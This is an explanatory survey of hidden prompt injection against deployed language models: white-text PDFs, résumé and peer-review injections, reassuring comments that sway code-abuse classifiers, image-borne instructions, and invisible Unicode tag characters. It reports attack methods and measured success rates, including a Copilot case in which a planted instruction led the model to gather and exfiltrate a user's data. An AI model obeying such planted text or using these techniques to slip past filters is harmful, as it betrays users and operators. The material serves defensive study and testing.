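# How reliably safety filters in deployed language models stop hidden instructions

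## Hidden instructions and the layers meant to stop them

A large language model is a program that takes in text and predicts, piece by piece, what comes next. Companies use these models to build assistants, such as a chatbot on a shop's website or an agent that browses the web and fills in forms. These assistants process a lot of text that neither the company nor the user wrote, and some of it contains instructions. A hidden instruction is an instruction in a model's input that the user cannot see or would not recognise as one. It may be white text on a white web page, or a string that looks like nonsense but that the model can decode into a sentence.

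Several safeguards are meant to keep such an instruction from taking effect. The developer has usually trained the model to refuse some requests and to ignore instructions from sources without authority. A guard classifier, a separate model that labels text as safe or unsafe, may screen the model's inputs and outputs. Other software may clean the input beforehand or check the assistant's actions before it takes them.

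### One stream of tokens

An assistant's input has at least three sources. The company that deploys the assistant, known as the operator, writes standing instructions, such as "answer questions about our products". The user types a request. Outside content arrives from files, web pages and other programs. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024), a paper from OpenAI, describes the corresponding message types (system messages, user messages and tool outputs) and the special tokens that separate them. According to OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, the surrounding software rather than the model always sets a message's type, or role.

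A tokenizer then converts all the text into a single sequence of tokens, the numbered units a model processes. Sentences from a stranger's web page and sentences from the operator become the same kind of token, as do the markers between them. If the model gives the operator's sentences more weight, it does so because training made this likely, and no separate mechanism enforces it.

Older systems had the same weakness, and engineers have mostly fixed it. Schneier (2024), in *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity*, describes how the telephone network once carried control signals on the same channel as voices, so a caller could whistle commands to the switch. In the 1980s, a new signalling system moved the commands to a separate channel. Databases were vulnerable to SQL injection, in which an attacker types part of a command into a form field and the database executes it. Programmers now prevent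 this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the user's text to the database separately, so the database cannot treat the text as a command.

Language models have no built-in distinction between instructions and data. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, writes that inside a model "there is only ever 'next token'", and concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix of the kind SQL injection has. Marking, training and detection all try to add the missing distinction. Researchers can still estimate how much of it a given model has learned. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024) formally defines the separation for models that answer a single prompt and gives a way to estimate it from a model's outputs alone.

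### Prompt injection and jailbreaks

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow instructions its user or operator did not give. The company Preamble says in *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* that it privately reported the flaw to OpenAI on 3 May 2022. Ten days later, the Twitter user @himbodhisattva used the phrase "prompt injection". The software developer Simon Willison came up with the same name in September, and his posts made it widely known. He has since acknowledged that @himbodhisattva used it first.

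Willison (2022) wrote *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* in response to a set of examples by Riley Goodside, who had asked OpenAI's GPT-3 to translate a sentence into French. The sentence contained an instruction to ignore the model's directions and write something else, and the model did. Willison attributed this to the ordinary programming practice of joining a fixed instruction and a user's text into one string. He hoped for an interface with separate slots for instructions and data. Four days later, in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection*, he admitted that he knew how to prevent SQL injection but had no reliable way to prevent prompt injection. By April 2023 he had added a note that separate slots looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, to build on the models then available.

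In these early cases the attacker was the user, whose own text overrode what the operator asked for. This is called direct prompt injection. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for*, where the instruction arrives in a web page, file, email or tool result. The user has then done nothing wrong and is often the victim. An attacker can leave the text on a public page and wait for a search to retrieve it, send it by email, or trick people into pasting it in themselves. Greshake and colleagues also observed that some systems did not apply their input filters to retrieved material.

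A jailbreak is an input by which the user gets a model to produce what it was trained to refuse. Willison (2024) complained that people kept confusing jailbreaking with prompt injection. His test for prompt injection, which maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces, is whether anyone joined trusted and untrusted text. A user prompting a bare model can attempt a jailbreak, but by this test cannot attempt a prompt injection, because there is no trusted text to inject into. The two can occur together, since a planted instruction may be written to get past a model's refusals.

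### The path of a document through an assistant

Suppose a gardening club publishes its newsletter as a PDF containing a line in white type that tells any AI assistant to end its summary by recommending the club's plant sale. A user uploads the file to an assistant and asks for a summary. The company that deploys the assistant pays a separate developer for access to the model. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) notes that the model is only one part of what a user interacts with, alongside monitoring, policy enforcement and other layers. Products differ in which layers they have and in what order, but a fairly full set would handle the newsletter as follows.

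**Text extraction** converts the file into a string of characters. The deploying company usually runs this step, unless the model developer's service accepts files directly. A PDF stores letters along with their colour and position, and a simple extractor keeps the letters but drops the colour. Every later program in the chain therefore receives the white line as ordinary text, while the user, who looks at the page and not at the extracted string, still cannot see it.

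**Normalisation** standardises the extracted string by unifying variant characters and removing unwanted ones, such as invisible characters, which are present in the text but take up no space on screen. If anyone runs this step, it is normally whoever runs the extraction. The club's line consists of ordinary letters, so normalisation leaves it unchanged.

A **guard classifier** labels the cleaned text, and the surrounding software uses the label to block the text, flag it or let it through. Either company may run one. A classifier trained on violent or illegal content would not be expected to flag a plant sale, but one trained to spot injected instructions might. David C is wary of lists of known bad phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. If the detector is another language model, the injected text can target it too. Willison's 2022 post gives an example in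 which that text includes an instruction for the detector to report nothing.

**The model** receives the operator's instructions, the user's request and the newsletter as one sequence. It produces either a reply or a tool call, which is a request for another program to do something. The model developer is responsible for the training, and the deploying company decides how to present the newsletter. OpenAI advises deploying companies to put outside text in a marked block or a structured format, because otherwise it can be extremely hard for the model to tell a planted instruction from a real one. If training and marking both work, the summary covers the pruning and leaves out the advertisement.

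**Output check.** This filter takes the draft reply and returns either that reply or a refusal. Again, either company may run it. According to the data-industry publisher TDWI (2026), filtering outputs handles unfamiliar inputs better than filtering inputs does, but it causes delay and false alarms. It would do little in this case, because a summary that ends with a friendly word about a plant sale looks like a good summary.

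**Check on actions.** This layer allows a proposed tool call, denies it or asks a human to approve it. It is the responsibility of the deploying company, whose code carries out the call. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* recommends that application code compare every tool call with what the user is authorised to do, and that a person approve payments, data exports and deletions. David C relies mainly on limits like these, because fixed rules in ordinary code do not depend on how a model interprets a sentence. He also cites a principle from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model processing someone's text should have no more privileges than that person, so an assistant reading a stranger's email could do only what the stranger could do.

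The newsletter triggers no action, so the last check has nothing to examine. If the white line had contained an instruction for the assistant to forward the user's address book, this check might have mattered most.

### Hidden from the reader, hidden from the filter

An author can hide text from the person who looks at a document or from the software that screens it. In their survey of delivery methods, Greshake and colleagues mention both instructions hidden from the user on a web page and instructions encoded to get around filters.

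The white line in the newsletter is hidden only from the person reading it. A classifier that receives the extracted text gets every word, so if it lets the line through, it does so because of what it was built to catch. An encoded instruction, by contrast, may be fully visible on the page, where a reader takes it for a serial number or a printing error. The filter also receives the characters but fails to match them to anything it learned to flag. Such an instruction depends on an input transformation, a change to the form of a text that leaves its meaning recoverable, and it has an effect only if the model can recover the meaning that the filter missed.

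An author can combine the two, for instance by writing encoded text in white type. Some invisible characters hide an instruction from both the reader and the screening software, when the software discards or ignores them and the model does not. Instructions can also go unnoticed without either kind of hiding. The *Model Spec* discusses instructions written in plain words inside a long, otherwise innocent message, which a user may paste in without noticing them.

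The two kinds of hiding need different remedies. Showing the user the extracted text would expose the white line, but it would not help a filter that cannot interpret an encoding. Decoding the input before checking it partly solves the filter's problem but leaves the user no better informed. A claim that a product "detects hidden text" therefore means little unless one knows whether the text was hidden from the user or from the filter.

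### Refusing content and ignoring a source

Developers train models to refuse some requests because of what they ask for, and to give instructions more or less authority depending on where they came from. A model that refuses to explain how to build a bomb should refuse whoever asks, and OpenAI applies the same rule to answers written backwards or in cipher. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) ranks the sources of instructions from most to least trusted as system, developer, user and tool, where "developer" means the deploying company. Under OpenAI's *Model Spec*, files, quoted text and tool outputs have no authority by default, and the model should treat any instruction inside them as information. Anthropic uses a similar idea in *Claude's Constitution*, which names Anthropic, operators and users as the "principals" its model serves.

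The line about the plant sale shows why refusing harmful requests does not stop every hidden instruction. It asks for nothing harmful, and the model should have written the same closing sentence if the user had requested it. OpenAI gives a similar example, in which an operator has a model label comments as spam or not spam, and a cryptocurrency advertisement includes a note telling language models that it is certainly not spam. A model that obeys the note fails at its task, even though its answer is harmless. Checking the source of an instruction also has a limit. When a user asks for a weapon recipe, only refusal helps, because the user is a legitimate source of instructions.

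Wallace and colleagues kept the behaviours apart in training. When instructions conflicted with a higher-ranked source, they taught the model to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked text. They deliberately left jailbreaks out of the training data to test whether this behaviour would carry over to them. By 2026 OpenAI was attributing failures on both unsafe requests and injected instructions to one root cause, that the model follows the wrong instruction. That is fair when a system message contains a safety policy and a user asks the model to break it. A model that ranks sources can enforce a content rule this way, but having the rule doesn't help it rank sources.

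The ranking is also difficult to apply. A model that never followed instructions in lower-ranked inputs would be safe from injection, but Wallace and colleagues point out that it would also be much worse at following instructions. Their 2024 version nonetheless assumed that every instruction in a web page or tool result was unwanted. The later *Model Spec* is more permissive. Someone who asks a coding assistant to add a feature expects it to follow the instructions in the project's own files, so the model has to judge which of them the user would want followed. It has to make the same judgement about a planted instruction that resembles part of the task.

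The written rules also go beyond the training. The *Model Spec* has six levels of authority, including one for sources with no authority, while *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that earlier published methods stop at three or four. OpenAI describes the document as partly a target and acknowledges that its production models do not yet fully match it.

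## Ordinary text hidden by formatting or placed in images

White text on a white page, like the line in the gardening club's newsletter, is invisible only to human readers, because text extraction passes the words to the filter and the model without their colour. The same is true of tiny text and many hidden parts of a web page.

### What text extraction keeps

A PDF can hold both commands for drawing a page and text that software can read. The text layer is used for searching, copying and reading aloud, but it need not match the visible page. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) lists four ways to exploit the difference: text in the same colour as its background, text about one point in size, text placed off the page or behind another object, and layers that a viewer does not display.

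A web page can hide text in a similar way. Its HTML contains the words, and a style sheet determines how, or whether, the browser displays them. A simple extractor reads the HTML without applying the styles, so it also extracts text that the browser doesn't display.

*Hidden prompts in web content* (Saxton, 2026) describes a small test of this that one person ran on his home system in September 2026 and published in October. He put up a fake council page about bin collections, planted six instructions in it, and asked his assistants about the bins.

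| Where Saxton put the instruction | Could a visitor see it? | Did it reach the model? |
|---|---|---|
| Comment in the page's HTML | No | No |
| Block that the style sheet tells the browser not to display | No | Yes |
| White text on a white background | No | Yes |
| Alt text, the written description attached to an image | No | No |
| One-pixel element that screen readers skip | No | Yes |
| Ordinary note addressed to AI assistants | Yes | Yes |

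The extractor dropped the comment and the alt text because it kept only what counts as page text in HTML. Other software may keep different elements. For example, a tool that gives a model the page's raw source would include all six elements.

The hidden instructions reached the model but did not work. Saxton asked his question by three routes, one of them an agent that could run commands and send email. All three gave the correct price, listed the four instructions as untrusted text and took no action. The planted instructions included a request to say that the service was free, which a model could have followed without using any tools, but no answer repeated that claim. Saxton checked afterwards for new files, tasks and emails and found none. He still doesn't rely on the result, because the next page will use different wording. His system has a rule, outside the model, that stops any process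 that has read a web page from writing, sending or running anything.

In *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, Howard (2026) gave two AI assistants, Claude and Codex, an algebra quiz with five printed problems and an optional challenge, and asked for worked answers. In one version, the PDF's text layer also contained a sixth problem and a few odd demands, including one that the assistant identify itself. Both assistants ignored the odd demands but solved the sixth problem, even though each noted that it was missing from the printed page. Neither added anything when given the unaltered quiz. Howard ran each combination only once, so the test gives no failure rate, but it does show a plausible weak spot, which is that assistants may follow hidden instructions that fit the rest of the document, as another equation does in an algebra quiz.

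### Papers, résumés and court filings

People were hiding text for language models soon after the first chatbots could search the web. Schneier (2025), in *Hiding Prompt Injections in Academic Papers*, thinks the earliest example dates from early 2023, when Mark Riedl used hidden text to convince Microsoft's Bing that he was an expert on time travel. Job applicants and then academics took up the trick.

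In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei reported that some preprints, papers posted online before peer review, contained hidden instructions. Their authors expected some reviewers to give the manuscript to a chatbot. Most of the papers came from computer science departments at 14 universities in eight countries, according to The Decoder. Zhicheng Lin's commentary *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) reports 18 affected manuscripts on the preprint site arXiv. Some hidden texts were direct orders to write a positive review, and others were long lists of assessment criteria that almost any paper would meet.

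One author defended the instructions as a trap for reviewers who secretly used AI. According to Search Engine Journal, Lin rejected this because a trap would tell the AI to stop reviewing, whereas these instructions told it to be generous. The practice continued after the publicity. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* (2026) describes a preprint with an instruction in tiny type inside a figure, in exactly the same colour as the graph. The instruction was easy to miss by eye but still searchable, and Nick Brown, who investigates suspect papers, found it by searching the PDF for "ignore".

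Cases like these show that people try, but not how many. To estimate how many, Zhang and colleagues used 196,682 résumés from the recruitment company hireEZ, with personal details removed. Of these, 83,277 came from a candidate-matching product between July 2024 and November 2025, and 113,405 came from employers' applicant-tracking systems and went back to July 2019.

Their main detector first applied fixed rules to the PDF to find tiny type, text close to its background in colour, and areas that left almost no ink on the page. It then sent only the suspicious passages to GPT-5, an OpenAI model, which classified each as deliberately hidden or not. The detector flagged 2,030 résumés, 1.19% of the first set and 0.91% of the second.

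The researchers checked samples by hand and estimated that 86.1% of the flags were right. If that holds for both sets, about 1,750 of the flagged résumés contained deliberate hidden text. They call their estimate a conservative lower bound because the detector may have missed some. They also inspected 100 résumés that this detector and a second one had both passed, and found no hidden text. This is weak reassurance, because up to about 3% of the 61,151 résumés the sample represented could still contain it. The true share could therefore be around 4%, or slightly below the published 1%.

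Most of this hidden text did not contain an instruction. In 90.5% of the flagged résumés in the first set and 95.7% in the second, applicants hid lists of skills, invented experience or phrases from the job advertisement. Zhang and colleagues count this as prompt injection too. Counting only commands to the AI leaves roughly 140 résumés, or about one in 1,400, so the study does not show that 1% of applicants give the AI commands.

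Between 2019 and 2023, when few employers screened with language models, 0.6% to 0.8% of résumés in the tracking systems already contained hidden text. Those applicants were trying to fool keyword searches. The rate rose to about 1.2% in 2024, then fell to 0.67% in the second half of 2025. The paper's abstract reports a noticeable increase over the past one to two years, which fits the rise in 2024 better than the later decline. The number of résumés with hidden text in the candidate-matching product kept growing because total applications grew faster than the rate fell.

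Filters can also miss hidden keywords even when they can read all the text. The researchers built a test set of 10,000 résumés, 1% of them with confirmed hidden text, and ran three general prompt-injection detectors on it. PromptGuard caught 5% of the résumés with hidden text and PromptArmor 7%. DataSentinel caught 87%, but it also flagged nearly all the harmless ones. A concealed list of programming languages reads exactly like an honest list, so a text filter can't tell them apart. The useful evidence is that a human could not see the concealed list, but the extractor discards that evidence. A detector has to compare the visible page in the original file with the text layer.

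Fabricated skills may also work better than commands. *ResumeShield* (2026), a paper on defending résumé screening, suggests this is because many systems sort a résumé into fields such as skills and education before scoring it, and an invented skill fits into a field where a command does not. It also cites experiments in which hidden self-praise raised an applicant's ranking when few people used it and candidates were otherwise similar, but the advantage collapsed once many applicants used it.

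In July 2026 a man representing himself in a Connecticut lawsuit filed a motion with a message in three-point white type, scattered through the document, telling any AI model to make its output agree with the filing. Court staff noticed that the pages had more white space than those in his earlier filings. The court warned him and set a hearing, and on the morning of the hearing he filed more hidden text. According to Search Engine Journal, the judge sanctioned him on 6 August and wrote that the attempt was improper even though it had "failed to strike a target". The man said he had been auditing whether the court used AI.

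A Brazilian labour court took the same view of two lawyers, fining them 10% of the value of the claim without asking whether any AI had read their hidden sentence. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Brasile* reports that the sentence told an AI to contest the petition superficially and leave its documents unchallenged, so the likely target was the other side's assistant, not the judge's. These rulings show how courts treat such attempts but are not evidence that the attempts work.

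### How often assistants obey

The reviewer prompts of 2025 did not clearly work either. *Publish to Perish* (2025) tested them on GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and also requested reviews without the hidden text, a comparison many demonstrations omit. GPT-4o gave very high ratings even without the hidden text, so a glowing review of a paper containing it did not show that the text had worked. GPT-4o also ignored a hidden request to mention no weaknesses. In Lin's own testing, hidden prompts made no difference when the user explicitly asked for a critical review.

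In later experiments, models followed hidden instructions much more often. In the preprint *How to get your paper accepted by an AI reviewer*, Torrielli, Locci and colleagues (2026) ran 5,600 trials on papers from two machine-learning conferences, all published before November 2022. ChatGPT followed the hidden instructions in 78% of cases and Google's Gemini in 86%. Instructions near the beginning of a paper consistently had more influence than later ones.

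The journal *Scientometrics* published a larger version in July 2026. According to Search Engine Journal, Torrielli and colleagues ran 100 real papers through ChatGPT and Gemini, placed instructions at three positions in the document, repeated each run five times and collected 42,000 outputs. They used five types of instruction: make the review more favourable, make it less favourable, refuse the task, put an invisible watermark in the review, or send the reviewer to an outside web address, which would alert the conference organisers.

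Positive steering, forced refusal and redirection each succeeded more than 98% of the time on both systems. The watermark appeared in 94.27% of ChatGPT's outputs and 88.17% of Gemini's. The refusal and redirection results are more convincing than the positive steering result, because an assistant has little reason to refuse a review or point to a stranger's website unless the paper contains an instruction to do so. The positive steering rate has to be compared with how the same papers fare without the instruction, as the GPT-4o test showed. The rates are higher than in the preprint, but the two versions differ in size and probably in the exact instructions, so the increase does not show that the assistants became more likely to follow hidden instructions.

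The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) hid instructions in every paper submitted for its 2026 meeting to catch reviewers who broke its rules by using a chatbot. *IntraGuard* (2026) reports that the conference rejected the submissions of 398 reviewers as a result. Chatbots used by people who did not know about the test had therefore followed hidden instructions hundreds of times. Nobody knows how many other reviewers used a chatbot that ignored the instructions, so these cases do not give a success rate.

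NeurIPS, another machine-learning conference, tried the same in 2026, with instructions to use telltale phrases. The Scientist's *A Trap for AI Use in Peer Reviews Sparks Controversy* (2026) reports that Sören Auer, a reviewer, sometimes converts PDFs to Word files, which made some of the prompts visible. The formatting had hidden these prompts only while he viewed the file in the expected program. He initially rejected the first paper, blaming its authors.

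### Comments addressed to an automated inspector

The hidden text in the cases so far targeted an assistant that someone had asked for help, but it can also target a model that works as a filter. Cloudflare runs small programs called Workers for its customers and uses language models to check them for abuse. In March 2026, its threat researchers found a script with thousands of lines of comments, in several languages, assuring any AI that the code was safe (Cloudflare, 2026). Computers skip comments when they run a program. A programmer who opened the file would see the comments at once, but an automated check may not involve a programmer.

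Cloudflare then measured whether such comments help malicious scripts get past the models. Its researchers added varying numbers of reassuring comments to 100 scripts known to be malicious or abusive, and tested them on seven unnamed models in 18,400 calls. With no comments added, the models flagged an average of 67.3% of the scripts.

Even a few comments could lower detection. With as few as 20, one of the cheaper, faster models fell from 90% to 67%. At 1,000 comments, however, detection rose again in several models. Another of the cheaper models reached 91%, and one of the most capable models rose from 67% to 76%. Legitimate code does not repeatedly claim to be legitimate, so the models treated that many reassurances as evidence of fraud, an effect Cloudflare calls a "repetition alarm". But a third cheaper model did worse with comments than without them, and the number of comments made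 almost no difference.

Cloudflare attaches more importance to the share of the file that the comments take up. Average detection fell to 53.3% when that share was below 1% and reached 99% when it was above 25%. Cloudflare concludes that a small proportion of comments can sway the model, while a large proportion makes detection more likely.

File size may account for part of this. The models caught nearly all scripts under 500 kilobytes but only 12% to 18% of those over 3 megabytes, whatever the comments said. The same 20 comments make up a much smaller share of a long script than of a short one, so the files with a low share were probably also the longest and hardest to judge. The results by number of comments are better evidence of the comments' effect, because Cloudflare varied the number within one set of scripts. Long files look like the bigger problem for a company that relies on this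 kind of check. Even if no comments address the AI, a few malicious lines in a large, legitimate code library may lie beyond the text the model can process, or the model may overlook them among the rest of the code.

### Instructions inside images

Many current models accept pictures as well as text. They process pictures directly, without first extracting the words as text, so a filter that examines only text cannot check those words. Some systems first run optical character recognition (OCR), which converts pictured letters into characters, but OCR may fail on lettering that the model can still read. An instruction in faint or distorted lettering can therefore escape both the person and the filter, unlike the white line in a PDF, which is still extracted as text.

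The security company DeepKeep claimed in 2026 that this works on leading models, and named the weakness InkJect. According to IT-Online, the company hid instructions in images in public code repositories and had a model work on a feature that referred to them. In one test, a developer asked for a simple information page, and the model also built a login system with administrator credentials that an attacker could use. DeepKeep lists Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini and GPT-5.2 as susceptible. Its technology chief says these models would flag and refuse the same kind of attack in text form.

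DeepKeep sells protection for AI systems, and IT-Online reports that success rates varied by model but doesn't give them. Without those rates, readers can't tell whether a striking failure happens in one run in two or one in 200. The stronger claim, that a picture gets past training that stops the same words as text, would require testing each model many times with identical instructions in both forms and publishing both rates. The mechanism is credible enough to take seriously, but this report doesn't give enough information to estimate the size of the effect.

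### When the assistant reads the harmless version

A web page can also show users a harmful message that an assistant reading the page's underlying text does not see. Roy Paz, a researcher at the security company LayerX, built a page whose underlying text was mostly harmless video-game fan fiction. A custom font changed how the browser displayed the characters, so visitors saw a message encouraging them to take steps that would give an attacker control of their computer. An assistant that read the underlying text found the story and a stretch of apparent gibberish.

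In December 2025 Paz asked 11 assistants, including ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot and Gemini, whether the page was safe, and all of them said it raised no security concern. The instructions were addressed to the visitor and the models never received them in readable form, so this was not prompt injection, and training the models to resist planted commands would not have helped. An assistant that examined a screenshot of the page could have read the same text as the visitor, but it would then be vulnerable to instructions placed in images.

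LayerX reported the problem to the companies concerned. Microsoft accepted the report and, by Paz's account, was the only one to fix the problem fully. Google first rated it high priority but later closed the case. Anthropic closed it the day it arrived, citing a policy that excludes social engineering (attacks that work by tricking a person). Most of the others also called it out of scope. They have a point, since the attack succeeds only if the visitor carries out the steps by hand. But the visitor in this scenario was suspicious enough to ask the assistant for a second opinion, and the assistant vouched for a page it had not seen.

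## Invisible characters and whether models obey them

Some characters have no visible form, unlike white text on a white page, which a reader can reveal by selecting it or changing its colour. An author can place these characters in an email, a web page or the middle of a word without leaving a visible gap. Some language models can still read sentences written in them, and some will follow instructions written this way.

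### Code points, glyphs and tokens

Computers store text as numbers. Unicode, the standard for nearly all modern text, assigns every character a number called a code point. To display text, a program looks up each code point in a font and draws the matching shape, or glyph. If the font has no glyph for a character, the program normally draws an empty box, so the reader knows a character is there.

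The Unicode Consortium's guidance, *Display of Unsupported Characters*, makes an exception for characters classed as "default ignorable". A program that does not support them should draw nothing and leave no space. Most of these characters control layout, for instance by marking where a line may break, and it is better for a program to skip a command it cannot carry out than to display boxes. As a side effect, even a thousand of these characters in a row can be invisible.

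In October 2024, the linguistics blog Language Log gave a harmless demonstration in *Invisible text via Unicode tag characters*. It posted a file that seems to contain only an opening and a closing square bracket, but a script that lists every code point finds twelve more characters between them, which spell "Language Log". Some readers saw a row of accented letters and boxes there because their browsers had decoded the file with the wrong character encoding. Mark Liberman, replying to them, thought it would be safer if browsers always displayed such characters as gibberish.

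Whether a character is invisible depends partly on the program displaying it. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) describes a test of the 235 code points in Unicode's "control" and "format" categories. The researchers displayed each one in a terminal, a text document and a CSV file, and discarded any that were visible or disturbed the layout. That left 130, though the researchers warn that some may be visible in other programs.

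A tokenizer works from code points rather than the drawn page, so it processes invisible characters along with the rest. Its vocabulary is limited and may have no entry for a rare character, in which case many tokenizers split the character into bytes, the small numbers a file uses to store each code point. *Beyond Perplexity* (2026), a study of models with this kind of tokenizer, identifies rare characters in the training data by looking for these runs of bytes.

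A reader of Language Log posted the bytes of the bracket file. Each hidden character takes up four bytes. The first two never change and the last depends on the letter, so all three hidden g's have the same bytes. The hidden text is as regular as ordinary spelling, so a model that saw enough examples in training could plausibly learn to read it. Johann Rehberger, a security researcher quoted by Language Log, concluded in January 2024 that the training data had contained such characters. Outsiders cannot check this for models whose training data is secret.

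### Zero-width characters and Unicode Tags

Zero-width characters are common in ordinary writing. According to the Unicode Consortium's *Special Areas and Format Characters*, the zero-width space marks possible line breaks in languages such as Thai and Khmer, which do not put visible spaces between words. The zero-width joiner and non-joiner control whether neighbouring letters connect in Arabic, Persian and several Indian scripts. None of these characters stands for a letter, so a writer who wants to hide a sentence in them needs a code in which patterns of two different characters represent letters, as dots and dashes do in Morse.

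Unicode Tags need no such code because the block already contains an invisible counterpart for each ordinary keyboard character. The Unicode Consortium created them to label the language of a passage, deprecated them in version 5.1 of the standard, and later restored nearly all of them for emoji. Its *Language Tagging and Tag Characters* lists their current use as emoji flags for regions within countries.

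The designers kept tag characters separate from ordinary text so that any program could recognise and ignore them with a simple rule. The Unicode Consortium says they can express "only tag values and never textual content itself". A language model has no built-in rule for ignoring them, and it may have learned to treat them as letters if text in its training data used them that way.

The characters also survive ordinary copying. *On Seeding Watermarks to Detect Verbatim LLM Copy-Paste Responses* (Aiersilan, Yousefi and Pless, 2026) tested whether common software preserves tag characters. Word, Google Docs, PDF text export, Slack and two major email services preserved them, but posts on X and some versions of Apple Notes did not. A person can therefore copy a hidden instruction from a document into a chatbot without noticing.

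### The Copilot case of 2024

In January 2024, Riley Goodside showed that ChatGPT would follow instructions written in invisible tag characters. He pasted in a simple text with a hidden instruction to use the image generator, and ChatGPT used it. Rehberger then published a tool for writing and decoding such text. The technique became known as ASCII smuggling, after ASCII, the basic set of keyboard characters.

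Rehberger also reported a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that month. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Exposes User Data Risks*, the attack began with a malicious email or shared document containing an instruction that made Copilot search the user's other emails and documents without the user asking. Copilot then hid what it found in a link as invisible characters, so the link looked harmless. If the user clicked it, the data went to the attacker's server.

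Microsoft first rated the flaw as low severity. It reconsidered after Rehberger showed that the attack could steal one-time login codes, and had patched the flaw by July. Rehberger published the details on 26 August. Microsoft did not explain its fix, but he noticed that Copilot had stopped displaying links.

In Infosecurity Magazine's account of this case, the invisible characters hid the stolen data as it was sent out. The article does not describe the instruction that started the attack as invisible, though later writers sometimes cite the case as an example of invisible prompts. The case shows that a model could write tag characters accurately enough to carry data, but it is weaker evidence that invisible instructions worked on Copilot.

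In 2025 the researcher Viktor Markopoulos tested whether several assistants would follow invisible instructions. According to Android Authority, he found that Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek were susceptible, while ChatGPT, Claude and Copilot had protections. *Google Gemini AI Vulnerable to ASCII Smuggling Attacks, No Fix Planned* (2025), an entry in the OECD's incident database, reports that Google declined to fix the problem in Gemini. These findings don't show how often each assistant obeyed. They also don't distinguish a model that cannot read the characters from one that reads them and declines to act on them.

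### The Reverse CAPTCHA experiment

*Reverse CAPTCHA* (Graves, 2026) measured whether language models can read text that people cannot see. The title refers to ordinary CAPTCHAs, which are puzzles that people can solve and programs cannot. Graves, an independent researcher, wrote 30 trivia questions, each with a correct answer and a different, hidden one. He used invisible characters in the question to tell the model to reply with the hidden answer. A model that obeyed would give a reply that made no sense to the person asking, instead of answering the question.

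He wrote the hidden instruction in two ways, once in Unicode Tags and once in a code made of zero-width characters. He also varied what the system message, the operator's standing instructions, told the model:

- nothing about hidden text;
- that particular code points were present and contained a hidden instruction;
- the same, with complete rules for decoding it;
- complete rules again, but with the hidden text worded as an attack that told the model to ignore all previous instructions.

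Two encodings and four conditions make eight versions of each question. Adding a control version with no hidden text gives 270 test cases across all the questions. Graves ran them on three Anthropic models and two OpenAI models, with and without a tool that let the model write and run Python. He usually repeated each case three times, which would make 8,100 replies. Extra runs from the pilot stage brought the total to 8,308.

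A program graded the replies by searching for the two answers. It counted a reply as compliance only if it contained the hidden answer and not the visible one. It labeled replies containing both "partial", and the compliance rate excludes them.

| Model | Compliance without tools | Compliance with tools | Cohen's h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.8% | 49.2% | 1.37 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 6.7% | 51.1% | 1.07 |
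| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.9% | 71.2% | 1.16 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.1% | 1.6% | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.1% | 20.6% | 0.87 |

Cohen's h measures the difference between two proportions in a way that gives more weight to changes near 0% or 100%. For proportions p₁ and p₂ the formula is

h = 2·arcsin(√p₁) − 2·arcsin(√p₂).

For Claude Haiku 4.5, p₁ is 0.492 and p₂ is 0.008. The first term is 1.555 and the second is 0.179, so h is about 1.376. Graves reports 1.37, presumably because he used unrounded rates. By convention, an h above 0.8 is a large effect. Claude Sonnet 4 gained 54 percentage points to Haiku's 48, but its h is smaller because it started from 16.9%.

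### How tools help a model decode

A model without tools must decode the invisible characters into words while producing its answer, but a model with a Python tool can run a program to decode them and then read the output as ordinary words. Graves found that replies that obeyed the hidden instruction typically contained a short decoding program.

A filter on the input may not be enough, partly because the instruction first becomes readable inside the assistant, as the output of a program the model has just written. Graves suggests stripping the invisible characters before the model receives them and also flagging tool calls that decode Unicode. Such a flag would also catch a lot of legitimate work, since programmers routinely convert characters to numbers and back.

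Under the *Model Spec*, a decoded sentence would count as tool output and have no authority of its own. But in Graves's experiment, the far more trusted system message often contained a notice of the hidden instruction and directions for decoding it. A model could reasonably infer that the operator wanted it to decode the text, and perhaps to follow it.

Tools alone made little difference. Without a hint, compliance was at most 1.1% (one reply in 90) when models had no tools and between 0% and 11% when they did. With both a tool and a hint, the most susceptible combinations reached 98% to 100%. Explicit decoding instructions raised compliance by as much as 95 percentage points within a single model and encoding.

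The percentages in the table therefore average over very different conditions. Claude Opus 4 complied in 51.1% of cases with tools, but those cases include Unicode Tags with a hint, where it complied 100% of the time, and without one, where it complied close to 0% of the time. Graves interprets his hinted results as a measure of what models can decode when prompted. The figures without hints are the relevant ones for an attacker who controls only a web page or an email and cannot write in the system message.

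Graves's hints would be realistic if an attacker could influence the trusted part of the input. He mentions tool and plug-in descriptions, which some systems load from outside and place among the model's instructions. An attacker with that access could probably write the harmful instruction there directly, although invisible characters might still hide it from a human reviewer.

### Differences between the models

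The encoding that worked better differed between models. With tools and a hint, GPT-5.2 followed 69% to 70% of the instructions in zero-width characters and almost none of those in Unicode Tags. Claude Opus 4 followed every instruction in Tags but 48% to 68% of those in zero-width characters. Graves describes this as a difference between providers and suggests that their tokenizers handle the characters differently.

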